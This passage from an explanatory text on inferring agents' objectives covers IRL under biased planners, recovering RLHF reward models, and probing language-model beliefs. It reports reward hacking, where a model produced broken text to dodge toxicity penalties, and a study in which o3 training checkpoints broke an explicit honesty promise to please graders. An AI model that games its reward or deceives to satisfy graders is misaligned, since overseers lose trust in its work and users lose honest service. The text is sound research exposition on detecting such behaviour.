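Suboptimal behaviour does not necessarily make an agent's objective harder to infer. Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated agents with different biases and computed the exact posterior from records of 3, 15 and 30 steps. They scored the inference by its *log loss*, $-\log P(\text{true reward}\mid\text{record})$, averaged over many runs. Lower is better, and an observer who ignores the record scores $\log 64=4.16$ if the reward functions are equally likely beforehand.

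When the observer knew the type and strength of the agent's bias, every type except loss aversion had at least one strength that led to better inference than perfect optimality. With 30 steps, strongly optimistic agents were the most informative. Many other bias strengths made the inference worse, but the comparison shows that the observer's difficulty comes more from not knowing the bias than from the bias itself.

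In a driving simulation, for example, a driver is about to merge into another lane, and the observer considers four reward functions that differ in how much they reward speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four. One who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but tries to overtake by going off the road if speed matters a lot.

| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Information gained about the reward |
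|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

So the observer learns almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments an observer can learn nothing about the reward function from an optimal agent's behaviour, but can determine it completely from a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy.

These gains disappear if the observer assumes the wrong planner. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that biased agents were Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the record. Suppose, for example, that Ben follows a rule of thumb on his walks to lunch and stops for a doughnut twice, but the observer considers only near-optimal planners. The observer then puts the probability that Ben prefers the café at 1.2%. Its log loss is 4.4 if he does prefer the café and 0.01 if he prefers doughnuts. The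 average is 2.2, compared with 0.69 for someone who never watched him.

An observer who assumes the right general kind of bias avoids much of the error, even if the details are wrong. When a short-sighted agent planned over a short horizon, an observer who thought it discounted steeply still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports a similar result for agents who are still learning their task. In 150 simulated runs, an observer who treated a learner's behaviour as fixed learned almost nothing about its preferences, while one who allowed for learning but had the wrong setting for how the agent learns mostly did well.

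### Checks an observer can run

A wrong planner can fit one environment perfectly, so the natural test is to change the environment and see whether the predictions still hold. Suppose the shop now asks Carla to pay for the coat at once. With the right discount factor, the observer predicts that buying is worth $37-40=-3$ to her and that she accepts 5% of offers, compared with $39-40=-1$ and 27% with the wrong one. For the person who does boring work for 99 days, the best test would be to cancel whatever happens on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on predictions like this one, which depend closely on the reward function, rather than on average accuracy.

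This check can't detect a reversed planner, which makes the same predictions as the original everywhere. It can also raise a false alarm if the agent hasn't noticed the change or handles the new situation differently. Success in several environments doesn't guarantee success in the next one. The neural network that best predicted Shah and colleagues' simulated agents had recovered almost none of their reward.

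The observer can also **infer the reward under each planner and compare the results**. If very different planners lead to the same ranking of policies, the choice among them hardly matters. The comparison should use something like a STARC metric and cover every environment and discount factor the reward will be used with. Carla's two reward functions, for example, agree completely at a discount factor of 0.9 but disagree completely at 0.95. Agreement is weak evidence, though, if all the planners share a mistake. While Alice is putting off her paper, inferring her reward under a perfect optimiser, a Boltzmann-rational planner or a soft planner suggests that she doesn't care about it.

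The observer can test whether the whole list is wrong by adding **a catch-all class** that has no objective and allows any probability for each action, like the "devices" of Orseau and colleagues. Suppose Carla gets 20 offers to pay at once and accepts one. If every acceptance rate is equally likely beforehand, the catch-all gives her sequence of answers a probability of $1!\,19!/21!$, or 1 in 420. The model with a discount factor of 0.95 gives it 1 in 1,430, so the sequence is 3.4 times as probable under the catch-all. The model with 0.9 gives it 1 in 53, which is 7.9 times the catch-all's probability. The observer therefore has evidence against 0.95 even if 0.9 was never on the list.

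The observer can't use the catch-all to infer what Carla wants, and it exposes a wrong planner only if that planner fits badly. For example, the assumption that Alice is optimal and doesn't care fits her first eight days very well. The catch-all is also unlikely to win if the reward function can take any form, since the listed planners can then fit almost anything. Banerjee and colleagues could see that ordinary IRL failed to reproduce their inattentive driver partly because they allowed only two adjustable bonuses in the reward. A free noise parameter can also hide a bad fit. When Alice finally does the work, the observer who assumes optimality raises the noise level and treats her behaviour as close to random, although it was perfectly systematic.

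Apparent mistakes may also come from information missing from the record. A doctor may give a treatment because the patient looked pale, and it will look pointless to an observer who has only the recorded measurements. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) computes the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the agent's actions look optimal. If a tiny change is enough, the observer should ask what else the agent could see before adding a bias to the list. But a small change may also be enough to make a real mistake look optimal, so the result suggests missing information but doesn't prove it.

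Finally, the observer can calculate the regret of acting on each candidate reward function if another is true. Suppose Carla's friend uses a discount factor of 0.95 and can't tell whether the coat is worth 37 or 39 to her, but could find out by asking, at a cost of 0.2.

| What the friend does | Regret if the coat is worth 37 | Regret if it is worth 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends buying | 1 | 0 |
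| Recommends not buying | 0 | 1 |
| Asks first | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Asking is the safest choice, although it is not the best choice under either candidate alone. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) applies the same idea to imitation, looking for a policy that does well under every reward function in a class. It assumes that the true reward function is in the class, and the table relies on the same assumption. If Carla has no use for the coat and buys it only because she finds it hard to say no to the shop assistant, recommending it leaves her 38 worse off, and her friend could not tell this from the table.

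## Inferring the objectives of AI systems from what they do

Researchers can restart an AI system from the same state as often as they like, so it doesn't learn or get bored between trials, and they can estimate its policy as precisely as they need. They couldn't make a thousand copies of Carla, offer each of them the same coat and count how many buy it. Researchers can also put an AI system in environments they have designed and read the numbers inside it. They can even train agents to pursue a chosen objective and check whether a method of inference finds it, which nobody can do with people.

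But the planner is still unknown. Developers run a program that adjusts a neural network's numbers until its behaviour earns a high reward, so they don't write its decision procedure themselves. However many copies of the network researchers observe, they can't distinguish the resulting planner from its reversed version. Researchers often know which reward the developers used in training, but the agent's objective can differ from it.

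### Recovering the reward used in training

A language model writes text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train it to imitate existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model*, fitted to people's comparisons of different replies, scores each reply, and further training raises the average score. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage and $R$ is the score, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

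$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. The same formula described Ann when she left her default street only if there was enough to gain. Here the observer has an unusually good reason to assume this planner, because the training procedure aims at exactly this policy.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this relationship to recover $R$. Suppose we have two replies to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original, and don't know which is which. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $y_1$ is the trained model's reply are

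$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}=e^{\beta[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)]}.$$

The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. A program that learns to pick out the trained model's replies has therefore learned the reward function, up to the scale $\beta$ and a constant for each prompt. Potential shaping doesn't arise, because the method treats a whole reply as a single action.

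To test this, Beigi and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the lowest value, but the results table lists it as the highest.) When two replies were compared, the recovered and true rewards were higher for the same reply in 84 to 88% of cases.

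They also retrained the original model on the recovered reward. Its average score by the true reward rose from 2.15 to 4.41, compared with 4.55 for the model whose reward they had inferred. A method that learns directly from the two sets of replies, without an explicit reward function, reached 4.52. But researchers can examine an explicit reward function. Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into features. In a model that had learned to write long replies, they found features for padding, restatement and needless caveats. They needed examples of the fault, typically 100 to 500, to find these features, so the method is less useful for faults that nobody has noticed.

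Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, earlier tried a margin method on two much smaller models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, after training them to avoid toxic language. The recovered rewards sorted test sentences into toxic and harmless with 84% and 89% accuracy. These figures measure agreement with the sentences' labels, which is easier to achieve than agreement with the training reward. The researchers also paired harmless replies from the trained model with toxic ones from the original, so the data given to the program already separated harmless text from toxic text. Eight of the reward functions they recovered for the smaller model sorted sentences about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text.

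*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) measures this ambiguity by computing a posterior over reward functions and updating it in five rounds with new pairs of replies. A model trained on the reward inferred after the first round avoided toxic words by producing broken, repetitive text. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. On a dataset about helpfulness, the inferred reward scored the trained model's reply higher than the original model's in about 73% of pairs.

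Bou and colleagues present the narrowing posterior as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. This is weak evidence on its own, since an observer who wrongly considers only near-optimal planners also grows more certain each time Ben eats a doughnut. The retraining experiment is more convincing, because a badly wrong reward would probably have produced a visibly different model.

### The reward in training and the objective pursued

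All three studies look for what one stage of training rewarded. Suppose a model gives polite replies 80% of the time both before and after RLHF. Comparing the two versions would show, correctly, that RLHF did not reward politeness, but the model is still polite, perhaps because of its earlier training. The difference between the two versions is therefore not enough to infer what the model is now trying to do.

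A model can also earn a high reward while pursuing something else. In a well-known example, developers rewarded an agent in a video game for reaching a coin, and it learned to run to the right. This possibility is more worrying in language models that learn by solving programming tasks. Such a model might aim to write the code its users want or to get a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its work. The two objectives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users want.

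Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change a model's beliefs about what graders and users prefer to test which group it tries to satisfy. They make two copies of the model and train each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate a described behaviour. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes graders prefer, graders' preferences influence the model more than users' do.

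An early version of the test failed because it changed the model's beliefs about what only one party wanted. For instance, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership also adopted a coding style after reading that European law required it, because the model inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. Giving the parties opposite preferences removed this ambiguity. The revised test identified the right party each time on short Python tasks, using three models that the researchers had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively.

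They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Saved version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes graders reward finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes graders reward honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
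| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the graders preferred, so a model that cared most about its developers would have shown the reverse pattern. This is good evidence that pleasing the grader had become a much larger part of what this model pursued in tasks like this one. It doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other objective, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The released o3 may differ from these versions.

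*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how an agent's training history shapes its objective. Brown and Young trained small neural networks to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents had one target and others had two in succession. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs. The pairs included colours and shapes the agent had never seen.

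Most agents had consistent preferences in these new mazes rather than wandering aimlessly. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent, assuming Boltzmann-rational choices. For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. So when an agent went to the wrong object, it was usually because it had a different goal, not because it lacked ability. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents continued to value features of their first target after training on a second.

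Their explanation is that training raises the value of the target's features until the target as a whole is worth enough. In the simplest version, all of the target's features gain value at the same rate. Suppose training stops when the target is worth 4.

| Training history | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
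| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the second row, the agent already likes crosses, so training on the black cross needs to add only 2 more. After this training, the agent would choose the red cross over the black one 73% of the time, although the latest stage rewarded only black crosses.

The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 numbers to 298 agents. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less than it does in this example.

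An observer could use such a model to set a prior on an agent's reward function from its training history. An agent that mistakes a plus sign for a cross behaves much like one that enjoys both, but because the model describes only values, it does not distinguish between them.

### When the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs

Even if we know an agent's objective, we may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility under that model, and that the observer can see the utility of each outcome. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in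 the environment where the observer has watched it.

In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for a disease. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. A succeeds for all of these patients, and B succeeds for half of them. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The problem is to predict which treatment it will choose.

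Nothing changes for the 40% of patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway. The observer has never seen what either treatment does for the other 60% once a drug has improved their blood pressure, and the system could believe anything about this. So the system may expect A to succeed for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. Its estimate of A's advantage over B is therefore between $0.4-0.8=-0.4$ and $1-0.2=0.8$. Because this range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

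In general, let $z$ be the condition that the change imposes on everyone and $Y=1$ a success. When the agent has no other information about the individual case, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1,z)>P_{d^*}(Y=1,z)+1-P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is the worst the agent could expect from $d$, and the right side is the best it could expect from $d^*$. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with and the success rates among them were unchanged, A would be worth at least 0.9 and B at most $0.45+0.1=0.55$. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose A. Predictions are safest when the new environment resembles situations that were already common in the old one.

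Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the original environment may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit on A's advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the system pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of real successes as successes, the limit is −0.64. The limit is −1, which rules out nothing, if the observer doesn't know how the proxy relates to real successes, or if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what.

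These are limits on what an outside observer can learn. Seeing the agent succeed in more environments narrows the range of objectives it might have, and so would finding out what it believes.

### Ability, belief or goal

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines what GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, believed about its surroundings as it found its way through mazes drawn in text. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in the smallest mazes, with 7 squares to a side, and 79% in the largest, with 15. From behaviour alone, this drop looks like a limit on the model's ability.

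Some of the model's errors suggested a different goal. One set of mazes had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

They also trained a small network, called a *probe*, to decode the model's representation of each maze square from its internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. The researchers worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, so the researchers attribute a large share of the failures to false beliefs.

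That share is probably too high. One or two of the four moves are usually optimal on a map, so some wrong moves would be optimal on the decoded map by chance. Overall, the model's moves were optimal more often in the real maze (87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%), which suggests that the probe makes mistakes that the model doesn't.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied 3,194 decisions by the same model in a single maze with a key and a locked door. They combined probes with IRL, using the model's moves to infer how much it valued each state. They then calculated each move's expected regret, which is the value it lost averaged over the states that were possible according to the probe, and split this regret into two parts.

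Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the exit is on the left and a 40% chance that it is on the right, and reaching the exit is worth 1. If the agent goes right, its expected regret is 0.6. Of this, 0.2 is the *belief–action gap*, because by the agent's own beliefs going left was worth 0.6 and going right only 0.4. The remaining 0.4 is how much more than going left the agent would expect to gain if it knew where the exit was.

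| Average over all decisions | Before the model reasons | After it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best moves given its decoded beliefs, although those beliefs became less precise. The gap between the two was still 0.288 after reasoning in the 2,465 decisions where the probes had read the state correctly both before and after reasoning. On these figures, false beliefs can't explain all the bad moves.

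However, the gap depends on the inferred values, which are unreliable. In states left out of the fitting, the IRL model predicted 45.2% of moves made after reasoning but only 29.2% of those made before it. Guessing among the four moves would get 25% right. A move that seems to go against the agent's beliefs may serve a goal that the inferred reward function misses. Okcu and colleagues accept that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

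They also asked the model directly about its surroundings. In three cases it had chosen to walk into a wall even though it correctly answered that the wall blocked the way. In the decisions they examined, its preferred move changed 682 times as it reasoned, but at least one of its answers about the current state changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of these cases. Adding one sentence that recommended its second choice usually made it switch, even when it strongly preferred another move.

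The wall cases suggest a fault in the planner, since the model had the relevant fact and didn't act on it. Calling them mistakes still requires the normative assumption that the model doesn't value walking into walls, but few people would dispute that.
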